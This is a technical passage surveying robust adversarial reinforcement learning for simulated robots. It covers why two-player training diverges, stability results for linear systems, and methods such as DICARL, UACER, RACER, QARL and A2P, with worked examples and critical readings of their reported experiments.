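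Rajeswaran and colleagues partly remedy this by correcting the ranges with data from the target robot. After each episode on the target, their procedure gives more weight to constants that make the recorded motion likely. They tried it on a hopper whose mass and friction were far from the initial guess. After five episodes on the target, the policy reached a return above 2,500, roughly enough to hop for a full episode without falling. After 11 episodes, it reached a level that TRPO, starting from random weights, would have needed more than 20,000 episodes to reach. But the target was itself a simulation that some setting of mass and friction matched exactly, whereas no setting would exactly match a real hopper with play in its gears.

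## Why the training can diverge and what prevents it

RARL and AR-DDPG improve one player at a time. Each update would be sound against a fixed opponent, but the opponent also changes, so a step that helps the protagonist against the current adversary may hurt it against a later one. This problem occurs even in games where each player controls a single number.

### Circling and getting stuck

Suppose the protagonist chooses $\theta$ to maximize the return $J=\theta\omega$, and the adversary chooses $\omega$ to minimize it. The equilibrium is at $\theta=\omega=0$. If both players take gradient steps of size $\eta$ simultaneously, each step multiplies their distance from the equilibrium by $\sqrt{1+\eta^2}$. At $\eta=0.1$, the distance is twelve times as large after 500 steps. If they take turns instead, they circle the equilibrium indefinitely without converging to it.

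The *extra-gradient* method stops this circling. Both players take a trial step, compute the gradients there, then return to where they started and use those gradients for the real step. *Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Gehring and colleagues, 2021) uses a related method, competitive mirror descent, which accounts for the players' interaction at every update.

Looking ahead does not help in another small game, which Kamalaruban and colleagues constructed. The return is

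$$J(\theta,\omega)=\theta^2\omega^2-\theta\omega$$

with both numbers between −2 and 2. The equilibrium is again at zero, with a return of 0. However, both slopes also vanish wherever $\theta\omega=1/2$, and there the return is −1/4. At such a point the adversary has found its best reply, but the protagonist is at the bottom of a valley. Any change of $\theta$ would raise its return, and yet the slope is zero. With very small steps, training that starts at $\theta=1$ and $\omega=1.5$ ends near $\theta=1.78$ and $\omega=0.28$, although the protagonist could have guaranteed 0 by choosing $\theta=0$.

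Kamalaruban and colleagues prove that, in the limit of very small steps, both plain gradient steps and extra-gradient steps end on this curve from any start with $\theta\omega>1/2$. Rescaling the steps with exact curvature information doesn't help, because $\theta\omega$ then never changes. If a network's weights contained many separate directions like this, training would have to start close enough to the equilibrium in all of them. With a 90 per cent chance of doing so in each of 100 directions, it would succeed about three times in 100,000. Real networks don't split into independent directions, so this figure illustrates the concern but isn't a realistic estimate.

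### A linear system that alternating updates destabilize

In *On the Stability and Convergence of Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Hu and Başar (2020) applied RARL's alternating scheme to linear systems with quadratic costs, a common test case in control engineering. This game has none of the traps just described, because every point where both slopes are zero is an equilibrium, but alternating updates can still fail.

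In their example the state is one number $x$, which the protagonist's force $u$ and the adversary's force $w$ both affect:

$$x_{t+1}=2.7\,x_t-0.45\,u_t-0.15\,w_t$$

Without any control, $x$ grows by a factor of 2.7 at every step. Both players respond in proportion to the state, with $u=-Kx$ and $w=-Lx$, so each policy is a single number and

$$x_{t+1}=(2.7+0.45K+0.15L)\,x_t$$

The system is stable if the factor in brackets lies between −1 and 1. Instead of a return to maximize, the protagonist has a cost to minimize, the undiscounted sum of $x^2+u^2-2.0736\,w^2$. The adversary tries to maximize the same sum, and the last term charges it for using force. For a stable pair that starts at $x=1$, the total is

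$$J(K,L)=\frac{1+K^2-2.0736\,L^2}{1-(2.7+0.45K+0.15L)^2}$$

The equilibrium is at $K=-5.4957$ and $L=0.8834$, with a cost of about 34.

#### A stable start that is not safe

The factor is 0.63 at $K=-4.6$ and $L=0$, so the system starts out stable. The adversary then improves $L$ while $K$ stays fixed.

| $L$ | Factor per step | Total cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.63 | 36.7 |
| 1 | 0.78 | 51.3 |
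| 2 | 0.93 | 102.6 |
| 2.4 | 0.99 | 513.4 |
| Approaching 2.467 | Approaching 1 | Unlimited |

At the edge of stability, the protagonist's costs are $22.16\,x^2$ per step, while the adversary's penalty is only about $12.6\,x^2$. The adversary therefore still gains from every step, and since the state hardly shrinks, these gains can add up almost without limit. Its problem has no finite solution, and each improvement of $L$ moves the system towards instability. Zhang and colleagues used exact gradients and a step size of $10^{-10}$, so neither noise nor large steps can explain the divergence.

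The *Riccati equation*, which control engineers use to compute such costs, gives the same answer. Let $P$ be the worst-case cost from $x=1$ for a fixed $K$, and let $a=2.7+0.45K$. From a state $x$, the adversary picks the $w$ that maximizes

$$P\,(ax-0.15w)^2-2.0736\,w^2$$

This has a maximum only if $0.15^2P<2.0736$, that is, if $P<92.16$. Inserting the best $w$ gives

$$P=1+K^2+\frac{a^2P}{1-P/92.16}$$

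At $K=-4.6$ this becomes $P^2-77.74P+2042.27=0$. The discriminant is about −2,125, so no real $P$ solves it. At $K=-6.6$ the equation is $P^2-130.00P+4106.65=0$. Its solutions are 54.1 and 75.9, and the smaller one is the worst-case cost.

Zhang and colleagues call a policy *robustly stabilizing* if it is stable without an adversary and its Riccati equation has a solution below this kind of limit. The adversary then has a single best reply among those that keep the system stable. An equivalent test uses the $H_\infty$ norm, the largest ratio of the protagonist's weighted costs to the adversary's weighted disturbance, both measured as root sums of squares. Here it is

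$$\frac{0.15\sqrt{(1+K^2)/2.0736}}{1-|a|}$$

and the policy passes if the result is below 1. It is 1.33 at $K=-4.6$ and 0.95 at $K=-6.6$. Without an adversary, any $K$ between −8.22 and −3.78 gives a stable system, but only values between about −6.66 and −4.95 pass the test.

#### A safe start and too many steps

A robustly stabilizing start does not protect every schedule. At $K=-6.6$ the adversary's best reply is $L=-2.5606$, which gives a factor of −0.65. If the adversary finds this reply and then freezes, the protagonist's cost per step becomes

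$$\left(1+K^2-2.0736\times 2.5606^2\right)x^2\approx\left(K^2-12.6\right)x^2$$

The penalty on the state itself is now negative, because in a zero-sum game the adversary's penalty for using force counts as the protagonist's gain. A frozen adversary keeps incurring this penalty in proportion to $x^2$, so the protagonist benefits from a large state when $K$ is between about −3.5 and 0.

Gradient steps lead the protagonist toward instability because the total cost keeps falling as $K$ rises. The cost is 54.1 at $K=-6.6$, 12.5 at $K=-5$, 4.6 at $K=-4$ and −53.7 at $K=-3$, and it falls without limit as $K$ approaches −2.92, where the system stops being stable. Zhang and colleagues found that even tiny steps lead out of the stable region if the protagonist takes enough of them before the adversary moves again.

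### Solving for the adversary before every protagonist step

The remedy that Zhang and colleagues propose is a *double loop*. The inner loop trains the adversary until it reaches its best reply $L(K)$, and the outer loop then takes one small step for the protagonist:

$$K_{n+1}=K_n-\eta\,\nabla_KJ\big(K_n,L(K_n)\big)\,\Sigma_n^{-1}$$

Here $\Sigma_n$ measures how large the states are under the current pair, and dividing by it turns the gradient into a *natural* gradient.

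At $K=-6.6$, the proof allows step sizes up to about 0.018. A step of that size moves $K$ to −5.78 and lowers the worst-case cost from 54.1 to 35.0, close to the equilibrium's 34. The adversary's best reply changes from −2.56 to about 0.40, which reverses the direction of the disturbance, so continuing to train against the old adversary would have been a mistake.

Zhang and colleagues prove that if the initial $K$ is robustly stabilizing and the step size is small enough, every later $K$ is also robustly stabilizing, and $K$ converges to the equilibrium. The error bound after $N$ outer steps is proportional to $1/N$. The inner loop converges faster, with its error shrinking by at least a fixed factor per step.

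The cost alone would not keep the protagonist in the safe region. *Derivative-Free Policy Optimization for Linear Risk-Sensitive and Robust Control Design* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) points out that in ordinary linear control the cost goes to infinity at the edge of stability, which keeps gradient descent away from it. The worst-case cost, however, can stay finite at the edge of the robust region. In the example it is only about 65 at $K=-6.66$, and just beyond that no finite worst case exists. A step that is slightly too long can therefore cross the edge without the cost first becoming large.

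In simulations, shorter inner loops often worked as well. Training converged from robustly stabilizing starts with either one adversary step per protagonist step or simultaneous steps. Some runs with several adversary steps failed even from a good start, so more adversary steps don't always improve the outcome.

A bad initial policy can be corrected before adversarial training begins. Zhang and colleagues started at $K=-4.6$ and took gradient steps to lower the $H_\infty$ norm until it was below 1. Simultaneous updates then reached the equilibrium. In this example, training the protagonist alone until it converged would also have worked, because the best $K$ without an adversary is about −5.20, where the norm is already below 1. The policy at −4.6 fails because its training stopped too early. With a smaller penalty on the adversary's force, however, even a policy fully trained without an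 adversary could fail.

#### What carries over to neural policies

One NeurIPS reviewer of the paper (2020) notes that globally linear dynamics are rare in practice and that the method appears to rely on a known model. Another regrets that the analysis covers only controllers that see the full state. Two later results remove the need for a model but still require linear dynamics. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues bound the number of simulated trajectories for problems with a fixed number of steps, and *Provably Efficient Actor-Critic for Risk-Sensitive and Robust Adversarial RL* (Zhang, Yang and Wang, 2021) proves convergence for an actor-critic method.

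A nearly upright pole behaves almost linearly, so the analysis applies fairly directly to balancing. It applies much less to a walker, whose dynamics change abruptly whenever a foot lands. RARL also caps the adversary's force, doesn't penalize its use, and ends each episode after a fixed number of steps, so returns stay finite and the protagonist can't gain from a penalty on the adversary. The corresponding failure in RARL is a robot that falls in every episode, so that neither player collects much data about walking.

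Training the adversary fully can also lower performance, as Tessler and colleagues found when they gave the adversary more updates and the protagonist fewer within the same training budget. The linear result suggests that the protagonist needs a policy that can withstand the adversary before the adversary is trained further. This is only an analogy for neural networks, and no theorem establishes when the protagonist has reached that point.

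### Adding noise to the weights

Kamalaruban and colleagues tried to get out of traps by adding noise. In *Langevin dynamics*, a method from physics, a particle follows a force while random kicks move it about. Their algorithm, MixedNE-LD, updates the protagonist's weights in the same way:

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+\eta\,\nabla_\theta J(\theta,\omega)+\sqrt{2\eta}\,\epsilon\,\xi$$

Here $\xi$ is noise drawn from a standard normal distribution and $\epsilon$ sets its strength. The adversary's update is the same except for a minus sign before its gradient. Each player's weights then vary randomly, spending more time at values where the player does well, and the resulting weights approximate a sample from a mixed strategy. The algorithm averages the weights over a short run of these steps and moves the player's weights towards that average.

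In the game with the trap, suppose both players are stuck on the curve at $\theta=1.78$ and $\omega=0.28$. With $\eta=0.1$ and $\epsilon=1$, two noisy steps lower the expected value of $\theta\omega$ from 0.5 to about 0.48, towards the equilibrium. Kamalaruban and colleagues prove that such a decrease occurs from every point on the curve, but not that the players reach the equilibrium. They also assume noise 100 times as strong as in their simulations of this game, where the algorithm did escape.

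The MixedNE-LD experiments used eight simulated robots in an NR-MDP with $\alpha=0.1$, and each policy trained for 500,000 steps with five seeds. The baselines were DDPG with plain alternating gradients and DDPG with an extra-gradient optimizer. When mass or friction changed at test time, MixedNE-LD generally kept higher returns than the baselines. It also succeeded on the inverted pendulum, where the method of Tessler and colleagues had failed.

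The tuning favored MixedNE-LD, because the grid search tried 24 noise settings for it and only six for each of the other methods. The noise also fades quickly. By the time the algorithm first takes more than one noisy step per update, after about 69,000 updates, the noise has fallen to 3 per cent of its starting strength. Late in training, the method is therefore close to ordinary gradient training with averaged weights.

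Ordinary DDPG, trained without an adversary but with noise in the actor's weights, did as well as or better than the gradient methods that trained against one. Much of the benefit may therefore come from better exploration or smoother solutions rather than from finding an equilibrium. Kamalaruban and colleagues recommend this version when computation is limited.

### Limiting the effect of the disturbance

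Zhai, Luo and colleagues (2022) argue in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Dissipation Inequation Constraint* that the adversary has an early advantage when the system is unstable. Knocking over a double pendulum, for example, is much easier than learning to balance it. If the adversary learns first, nearly all the training data come from falls, and the protagonist may never see enough balanced states to learn from.

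They add a constraint from $H_\infty$ control. It uses a *Lyapunov function* $F$, which works like a measure of stored energy, and limits how fast that energy may grow:

$$\mathbb{E}[F(s')]-F(s)\ \le\ \tfrac12\left(\lambda^2\lVert w\rVert-\lVert r\rVert\right)$$

Here $w$ is the adversary's disturbance, $r$ is the signal the designer wants to protect from it, and $\lambda$ sets the permitted gain. Since $F$ is never negative, adding up the inequality over an episode gives

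$$\sum_t\mathbb{E}\lVert r_t\rVert\ \le\ \lambda^2\sum_t\mathbb{E}\lVert w_t\rVert+2F(s_0)$$

so the total effect can grow only in proportion to the total disturbance. With $\lambda^2=4$, $F(s_0)=10$ and a total disturbance of 50, it can't exceed 220.

The method, DICARL, trains a third network, the Lyapunov network, to estimate $F$ and subtracts a penalty from both players' objectives when they violate the inequality. The penalty is meant to steer the protagonist towards stability and limit changes in the adversary that would destabilize the system. In each round, DICARL trains the protagonist and the Lyapunov network first, then trains the adversary against the updated protagonist.

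Zhai and colleagues tested the policies with 100 combinations of masses, using seven training seeds per method. The table gives the percentage of successful episodes.

| Robot | PPO | RARL | NR-MDP | DICARL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inverted pendulum | 59.2 | 72.8 | 71.2 | 77.1 |
| Inverted double pendulum | 36.3 | 40.6 | 26.9 | 44.1 |
| HalfCheetah | 66.7 | 82.5 | 46.8 | 87.3 |
| Hopper | 14.6 | 20.4 | 12.9 | 38.4 |

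DICARL outperforms RARL by three to five percentage points on three of the robots. The only large gain is on the hopper, where the policy still fails in more than 60 per cent of episodes. The NR-MDP results support the concern about strong adversaries, since this method did worse than PPO without an adversary on every robot except the single pendulum.

The theory provides little support for the neural version. In control theory $r$ is usually an error, which should stay small, but Zhai and colleagues use the reward, which a runner should maximize. Their theorem also requires that $F$ is never negative, but the network learns the *advantage*, an estimate of how much better an action is than the policy's average, which is negative for worse-than-average actions. DICARL's success rates are therefore evidence that the penalty is useful, but the stability guarantee that motivated it does not apply.

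Lee and Lee (2026) argue in *Taming the Adversary* that such constraints add computation and need careful tuning. They instead have the players compete over a ratio, the protagonist's total cost divided by the adversary's total squared disturbance. Doubling the disturbance then helps the adversary only if the cost more than quadruples.

An adversary that maximizes the ratio of cost to the disturbance's sum of squares can do best by barely disturbing the system. Suppose the cost is 10 without a disturbance, and a disturbance whose squares sum to $k^2$ adds $5k^2$. The ratio is then 7.5 at $k=2$, 15 at $k=1$ and 1,005 at $k=0.1$. Standard $H_\infty$ control avoids this problem by starting the system at rest, where the cost without a disturbance is zero. Lee and Lee report better robustness than conventional baselines on simulated robots, but a weaker adversary could account for part of the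 calmer training.

### Averaging several critics

Instability can also come from the critic, whose estimates go out of date whenever the adversary changes. The protagonist then learns from the errors. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *UACER*, give each player five critics instead of one. The critics start from different random weights and use different activation functions, so that they make different mistakes. Each player's policy learns from the combined estimate

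$$Q_E=\bar Q+\beta\,\sigma_Q$$

where $\bar Q$ is the average of the five values and $\sigma_Q$ their standard deviation. If the errors were independent, averaging five critics would cut the typical error by more than half.

The second term makes the estimate optimistic. Suppose the critics value an action at 90, 95, 100, 105 and 110. Their average is 100 and their standard deviation is 7.9. Early in training, $\beta$ is close to 1 and the estimate is about 108, which encourages the policy to try actions that the critics disagree about. By the end, $\beta$ has fallen to 0.19 and the estimate is 101.5. SAC (*soft actor-critic*, the algorithm that UACER builds on) usually takes the lower of two critics' values. Wu and colleagues argue that this is too cautious when an adversary already lowers the protagonist's returns.

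The case for UACER rests on its experiments more than on its proof that the combined estimate converges to the true value. The proof assumes that each critic is right on average, which is what is in doubt. It also needs $\beta$ to approach zero, but with the paper's settings $\beta$ ends at 0.19 however long the run is, because the schedule depends only on the fraction of training completed.

Wu and colleagues built UACER on QARL, a method that makes the adversary gradually more rational during training. They ran 200 rounds with five seeds on four tasks, and tested the protagonist every five rounds under altered physical constants with the adversary switched off. They measured instability by averaging the percentage drops in return from one test to the next.

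| Task | SAC, no adversary | RARL | QARL | UACER |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cartpole, sparse reward | 60.5 | 56.4 | 35.7 | 17.4 |
| Walker | 3.4 | 3.9 | 4.5 | 1.7 |
| Hopper | 33.4 | 30.2 | 35.6 | 27.9 |
| Cheetah | 4.5 | 6.9 | 8.7 | 7.7 |

UACER was the steadiest on three of the four tasks. But SAC without an adversary was less steady than RARL on two of the four, so the task seems to cause much of the fluctuation. Percentages also exaggerate drops when returns are low, since a fall from 2 to 1 counts as much as a fall from 400 to 200.

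After training, Wu and colleagues froze each protagonist and trained a new adversary against it. These are the average returns, with the spread over five runs.

| Task | RARL | MixedNE-LD | QARL | UACER |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cartpole, sparse reward | 107 ± 183 | 0 ± 0 | 111 ± 189 | 335 ± 7 |
| Walker | 258 ± 50 | 233 ± 42 | 254 ± 47 | 342 ± 8 |
| Hopper | 14 ± 16 | 15 ± 14 | 9 ± 8 | 97 ± 17 |
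| Cheetah | 268 ± 52 | 227 ± 54 | 293 ± 42 | 313 ± 30 |

The largest gains are on Cartpole and Hopper, where the other methods often failed to learn the task at all. The paper labels the spreads as standard errors, but RARL's spread of 183 on Cartpole must be a standard deviation, because it is larger than the average return, and the standard error of five returns that can't be negative is never larger than their average. The size of the spread suggests that one or two runs succeeded and the rest scored close to zero. On Cheetah, UACER's lead over QARL is smaller than the spread.

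MixedNE-LD did no better than RARL here, apart from a negligible lead on Hopper. Wu and colleagues used a SAC version of MixedNE-LD, so their comparison doesn't overturn the earlier results, but the method's advantage depends on the algorithm and the task.

Removing any one part of UACER lowered its scores, and replacing the optimistic estimate with the minimum lowered them most. The gains from adding critics leveled off or reversed beyond five. Adding UACER's critics to RARL and MixedNE-LD generally improved both, though MixedNE-LD still scored close to zero on Cartpole. None of the experiments included an agent trained with the same critics but no adversary. Several critics and optimistic exploration might also help such an agent on a sparse-reward task, so how much of the gain comes from steadier adversarial training remains unknown.

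### Signs of trouble in the training logs

Returns against the current adversary are a poor guide to training progress by themselves, because they fall when the adversary improves, even if the protagonist is learning well, and can rise because the adversary gets worse. The patterns below are more specific, although each can have other causes.

| What the logs show | Possible cause | What to check |
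| --- | --- | --- |
| Episodes become short after the adversary's updates and stay short after the protagonist's | The adversary learns faster than the protagonist can stabilize the robot | Whether the protagonist can still do the task with the adversary switched off |
| The adversary uses its maximum force in almost every state | Brute force is enough, so the adversary has no need to learn good timing | Whether random pushes of the same size also topple the robot |
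| Returns rise and fall in a regular cycle | Each player keeps countering the other's latest policy | How the protagonist does against saved adversaries from earlier rounds |
| Both players' gradients are close to zero but the return is poor | Training has stopped at a point that is not an equilibrium | Whether noise in the weights or a new seed leads elsewhere |
| The critic's values keep growing while measured returns stay flat | The critic is extrapolating or still reflects an older adversary | The critic's predictions against the returns of new episodes |
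| The protagonist's objective improves while joint speeds or other state values grow | The protagonist profits from a charge on the adversary's force | The task reward and the charge as separate curves |
| Some seeds succeed and others score almost nothing | The outcome depends on the starting weights | The result of every seed, as well as the average |

The designer should save both players' weights at regular intervals, because the test against earlier adversaries requires them. Training at least one agent on the same task without an adversary also helps with the diagnosis. If its returns swing just as much, as SAC's did on the hopper, a weaker adversary is unlikely to remove the swings.

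## Setting the adversary's strength

Several of the failures above occur because the adversary is too strong for the protagonist at that point in training. The designer can lower the adversary's budget, but training against a weak adversary may leave the protagonist no more robust than ordinary training would.

### Too weak and too strong

In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Adversarial Perturbations in Action Space*, Liu, Kuang and Wang (2024) trained policies in an NR-MDP against adversaries of two strengths, $\alpha=0.01$ and $\alpha=0.2$. When the policy commands its maximum action, the weaker adversary can make the robot seem at most 2 per cent heavier, and the stronger one at most 67 per cent. In the undisturbed simulator, training against the weaker adversary did not lower returns, but training against the stronger one did on Hopper and HalfCheetah. On most robots,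 though, the policy trained against the stronger adversary kept a larger share of its return when masses changed. A policy that keeps a larger share can still have a lower return. For example, one that drops from 1,500 to 1,200 keeps 80 per cent of its return, but still scores lower than one that drops from 3,000 to 1,500 and keeps only half.

Much stronger adversaries can prevent learning altogether. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning as a Stackelberg Game via Adaptively-Regularized Adversarial Training*, trained a simulated car to merge onto a highway while an adversary controlled how aggressively another car drove. After about 20 iterations the adversary had learned to block the lane before the protagonist could enter it. The protagonist's reward, measured with the adversary switched off, fell to its lowest possible value and stayed there, because the protagonist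 had learned only to drive to the end of the ramp and crash.

Tasks that give a reward only for success are especially vulnerable to a strong adversary. Suppose a run gives the protagonist 1,000 episodes and the adversary cuts its chance of success to 1 in 1,000. The protagonist will then succeed once on average, with a 37 per cent chance of never succeeding. On walking tasks, the protagonist gets plenty of data, but of the wrong kind. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* plots 50,000 training steps of a walker under RARL, and the states cluster where the torso is low and tilted and the walker is hardly moving.

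A weak adversary is harder to spot. The highway policy trained with no adversary had a smooth, fast-rising reward curve, yet it did badly once the other car drove aggressively. Plotting returns with the adversary on and off helps. If the two curves are almost equal, either the protagonist has learned to handle the adversary or the adversary was always too weak to lower its returns. The designer can find out which by running the same adversary against a policy trained without one.

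### Changing what the adversary maximizes

Huang and colleagues give the adversary a reason to keep the task solvable. They train a third policy, the oracle, on whatever environment the adversary currently produces, and use its return to estimate $V^*(\nu)$, the best return that any policy could get there. The adversary then maximizes

$$-c\,J(\mu,\nu)+(1-c)\,V^*(\nu)$$

where $J(\mu,\nu)$ is the protagonist's return. (Huang and colleagues call the weight $\alpha$; it is $c$ here because $\alpha$ already stands for the budget of an action adversary.) At $c=1$ this is the usual zero-sum adversary. At $c=1/2$ the adversary maximizes the protagonist's *regret*, the gap between the best possible return and the actual one. Suppose it can choose among three environments.

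| Environment | Protagonist's return | Best possible return | Adversary's payoff at $c=0$ | At $c=0.5$ | At $c=1$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easy | 90 | 100 | 100 | 5 | −90 |
| Hard | 30 | 80 | 80 | 25 | −30 |
| Impossible | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The zero-sum adversary picks the impossible environment, while the regret-maximizing adversary picks the hard one. Once the protagonist earns 78 in the hard environment, the regret there is too small for the adversary to keep choosing it, so it has to look for another environment. In this example, the adversary prefers the hard environment for any $c$ between 0.25 and 0.73. However, if the oracle fails to solve a solvable task, the adversary will treat that task as impossible and avoid it.

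The protagonist's update also changes. In a *Stackelberg game* one player, the leader, commits to a strategy and the other responds. Huang and colleagues make the protagonist the leader, since engineers choose its policy before the real world tests it. The protagonist therefore follows the gradient of its return including the adversary's expected response:

$$\nabla_\theta J+\nabla_\theta\nabla_\phi f\,\left(-\nabla^2_\phi f+\lambda I\right)^{-1}\nabla_\phi J$$

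Here $\theta$ and $\phi$ are the weights of the protagonist and the adversary, $f$ is the adversary's objective, $I$ is the identity matrix and $\lambda$ keeps the matrix invertible. In the game $J=\theta\omega$ from the previous section, at $c=1$, the update direction is $\omega-\theta/\lambda$ instead of $\omega$. The extra term pulls $\theta$ towards zero, so with small steps the players spiral into the equilibrium. The computation is demanding because the matrix for an adversary with 6,000 weights has 36 million entries.

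In a second task, a simulated spacecraft had to land while the adversary delayed its commands by up to 10 steps. Huang and colleagues tested five values of $c$. The policies trained at 0.4 and 0.5 coped best with fixed delays, those trained at 0 were not robust, and those trained at 0.6 and 1 were too cautious. An automatic rule that doesn't consider how cautious the designer wants the policy to be did about as well as the best fixed values. It picks the $c$ that makes the weighted sum of the two terms' gradients as short as possible. For example, if the gradients are perpendicular and the protagonist's is twice as long, $c$ is 0.2.

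In the highway task, the policy trained at $c=0.5$ learned to cross the middle lane quickly and clearly outperformed both the zero-sum policy and the one trained with no adversary. But the zero-sum adversary received three updates for each of the protagonist's, which may explain part of the zero-sum policy's collapse. At $c=0.5$, the Stackelberg update gave steadier training than plain alternating gradients, and this comparison is less confounded.

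#### RACER: a charge for dangerous states

RACER, the method in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization*, requires no oracle. Its adversary receives

$$r_{\text{adv}}=-\big(r+R(s)\big),\qquad R(s)=\sum_i\beta_i\max(0,\,e_i-s_i)$$

where $s_i$ is a quantity such as torso height, $e_i$ is a threshold below which the robot is in danger, and the weights $\beta_i$ adjust during training. (For quantities that should stay low, the difference is reversed.) The adversary loses reward while the protagonist is close to falling.

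Suppose a walker earns 0.9 per step when upright and 0.2 when tipping over. An ordinary adversary, which receives the negative of that reward, gains 0.7 per step by tipping the walker. Subtracting a penalty $R$ of 0.5 in the tipped state shrinks the gain to 0.2. If $R$ is 1, the adversary gets −1.2 when the walker tips and −0.9 when it stands, so it does better to hold the walker up. Because the penalty depends on the robot's state, not on the push, large weights make the adversary help the walker balance, and the protagonist learns that stumbles correct themselves.

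In a test on a running walker, weakening the attack in dangerous states gave higher and steadier returns than setting its strength without regard to danger. Strengthening the attack in those states gave the worst returns. The table shows each trained protagonist's returns against a new adversary trained against it, with the standard deviation over five seeds.

| Task | RARL | QARL | RACER |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
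| Walker, running | 258 ± 50 | 254 ± 47 | 300 ± 47 |
| Hopper, standing | 153 ± 112 | 145 ± 196 | 190 ± 191 |
| Cheetah, running | 268 ± 52 | 293 ± 42 | 310 ± 27 |
| Cartpole, balancing | 497.8 ± 1.2 | 498.3 ± 0.6 | 498.5 ± 0.3 |

RACER has the highest average on every task, but its lead over QARL is at most about one and a half standard errors, on Walker. The comparison leaves out UACER, which had higher averages than RACER on Walker and Cheetah in a paper that reports the same RARL and QARL figures for those tasks.

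RACER's other component is *critic consistency regularization*. SAC uses the lower of two critics' values, so if the critics disagree strongly, the estimate is too low. RACER adds a penalty to the critics' loss:

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{(q_0-q_1)^2}{4(S+\delta)}\right]$$

Here $q_0$ and $q_1$ are the two values, $S$ is their average size and $\delta$ is a small constant. The best results came at $\lambda=10^{-4}$, where the penalty is almost certainly too small to matter. Both critics learn from the same target, which already pulls them together. If their values are 100 and 80, that pull is about 1.8 million times as strong as the penalty's. The differences in results across $\lambda$ also look like chance. The average return on Hopper was 93 without the penalty, then 67, 132, 88 and 122 as $\lambda$ rose from $10^{-5}$ to $10^{-2}$. Unless the code scales the penalty differently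 from the published formula, any real gain probably comes from penalizing dangerous states instead.

### Making the adversary more rational over time

Reddi, Tölle and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula*, leave the force limit alone and change how well the adversary chooses. Their method, QARL, adds an entropy term for each player, which rewards it for acting randomly:

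$$\max_\mu\ \min_\nu\ J(\mu,\nu)+T_\mu H(\mu)-T_\nu H(\nu)$$

$H$ is the entropy of a policy, and the temperatures $T_\mu$ and $T_\nu$ set how much it counts. The solution is a *quantal response equilibrium*, in which players choose better actions more often but not always. The adversary's policy becomes

$$\nu(b\mid s)\ \propto\ e^{-Q(s,b)/T_\nu}$$

which has the same form as RAPO's Boltzmann weights, so the lower the temperature, the more reliably the adversary picks the most damaging push.

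QARL lowers the temperature automatically. It draws $T_\nu$ from a gamma distribution and, after each round, moves that distribution as close as it can to a target with a mean of 0.001, while keeping the protagonist's expected return above a floor and the KL divergence from the previous distribution to no more than 0.5. On a hopping task the floor was 5, which excludes only policies that have failed completely. The temperature fell while the return was above 5 and held steady or rose while it was below.

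With the published settings, the starting temperature averages only 0.05. If one push reduces the protagonist's future return by 0.1 more than another, an adversary at that temperature is about seven times as likely to choose it. The adversary therefore acts at random only where its choice hardly affects the return, although Reddi and colleagues describe it as completely irrational early in training. Its choice often makes little difference at that stage, because the protagonist falls over whatever the adversary does.

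They compared QARL with SAC, which trains without an adversary, on 15 tasks with 10 seeds each. "Robustness" is the return under altered constants such as mass and friction. "Performance" appears to be the return against a newly trained adversary, although they also call it nominal performance in the discussion.

| Method | Performance relative to SAC | Robustness relative to SAC |
| --- | --- | --- |
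| QARL | +4.2% | +48.7% |
| RARL | −5.7% | +10.1% |
| MixedNE-LD | −16.6% | +20.0% |
| Force limit raised on a fixed schedule | −18.0% | +11.7% |
| Force limit raised by QARL's rule | −14.7% | −3.3% |

The bottom row is the most informative comparison because it applies the same automatic rule to the size of the force instead of the temperature. One possible reason for the difference is that QARL's protagonist faces full-strength but badly aimed pushes from the start, while the other protagonist faces almost no force at first and has to adapt later. However, averages of percentages can exaggerate improvements, since going from 2 to 10 on a task where SAC mostly fails counts as a 400 per cent gain.

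In another test, a four-legged robot had to cross a maze against an adversary that controlled the wind. RARL failed to learn the task, while the robot trained with QARL learned to anchor one leg and move with the others. It still reached the goal in wind four times as strong as in training. In the RACER experiments, however, QARL trails RARL slightly on two of the four tasks and leads by less than the spread in results on the other two.

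### Adjusting each disturbance

A schedule gives the adversary one strength for the whole episode, although a push that is harmless on open ground may be fatal on a ledge. A2P, the method of Liu, Kuang and Wang, instead adjusts the coefficient $\alpha$ of an NR-MDP as training proceeds. At each step it measures the distance $d$ between the two players' actions and compares it with a running average $\bar d$:

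$$\alpha\leftarrow\alpha+\eta\;\mathrm{sgn}(\bar d-d)\;\sigma\big(|\bar d-d|\big),\qquad \bar d\leftarrow\beta\,\bar d+(1-\beta)\,d$$

Here $\eta$ is a step size and $\sigma$ a function that squashes its input. The coefficient starts at 0.1 and must stay between 0 and 1. It rises when the adversary's action is closer than usual to the protagonist's and falls when the two are further apart. Liu, Kuang and Wang describe the reverse in their explanation, with a weaker attack when the actions are close. Neither version uses the protagonist's return, so neither measures whether a disturbance did any damage.

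The A2P experiments used four simulated robots, with five seeds and 121 combinations of mass and friction for each. A2P had higher returns than SAC and than a fixed coefficient on all four, most clearly on Hopper and Walker, and its training curves stayed close to SAC's. But the test of $\beta$ on Hopper raises doubt about the reason for these higher returns. At $\beta=1$ the running average stays at its starting value of zero, so every distance is above average and the published rule can only lower $\alpha$ until the adversary has no effect. This version had returns of 2,972 undisturbed and 2,566 under attacks on its observations. The best setting, $\beta=0.5$, had returns of 3,043 and 2,621, with standard deviations of about 480 and 810. A plot of $\alpha$ over training would show whether A2P's adversary was still active at the end of a normal run.

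#### Keeping a share of the return

Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, tie each disturbance to the damage it does. Let $Q_{\text{nom}}(s,a)$ be the best achievable return without disturbances and $Q_{\text{worst}}(s,a)$ the best achievable return under the most damaging attack. A disturbance preserves a share $q$ of the return if a policy adapted to it can still achieve at least

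$$Q_{\text{worst}}(s,a)+q\,\big(Q_{\text{nom}}(s,a)-Q_{\text{worst}}(s,a)\big)$$

The method then uses the largest strength that meets this condition. Suppose $q=0.6$ and the return without disturbances is 100 in two places.

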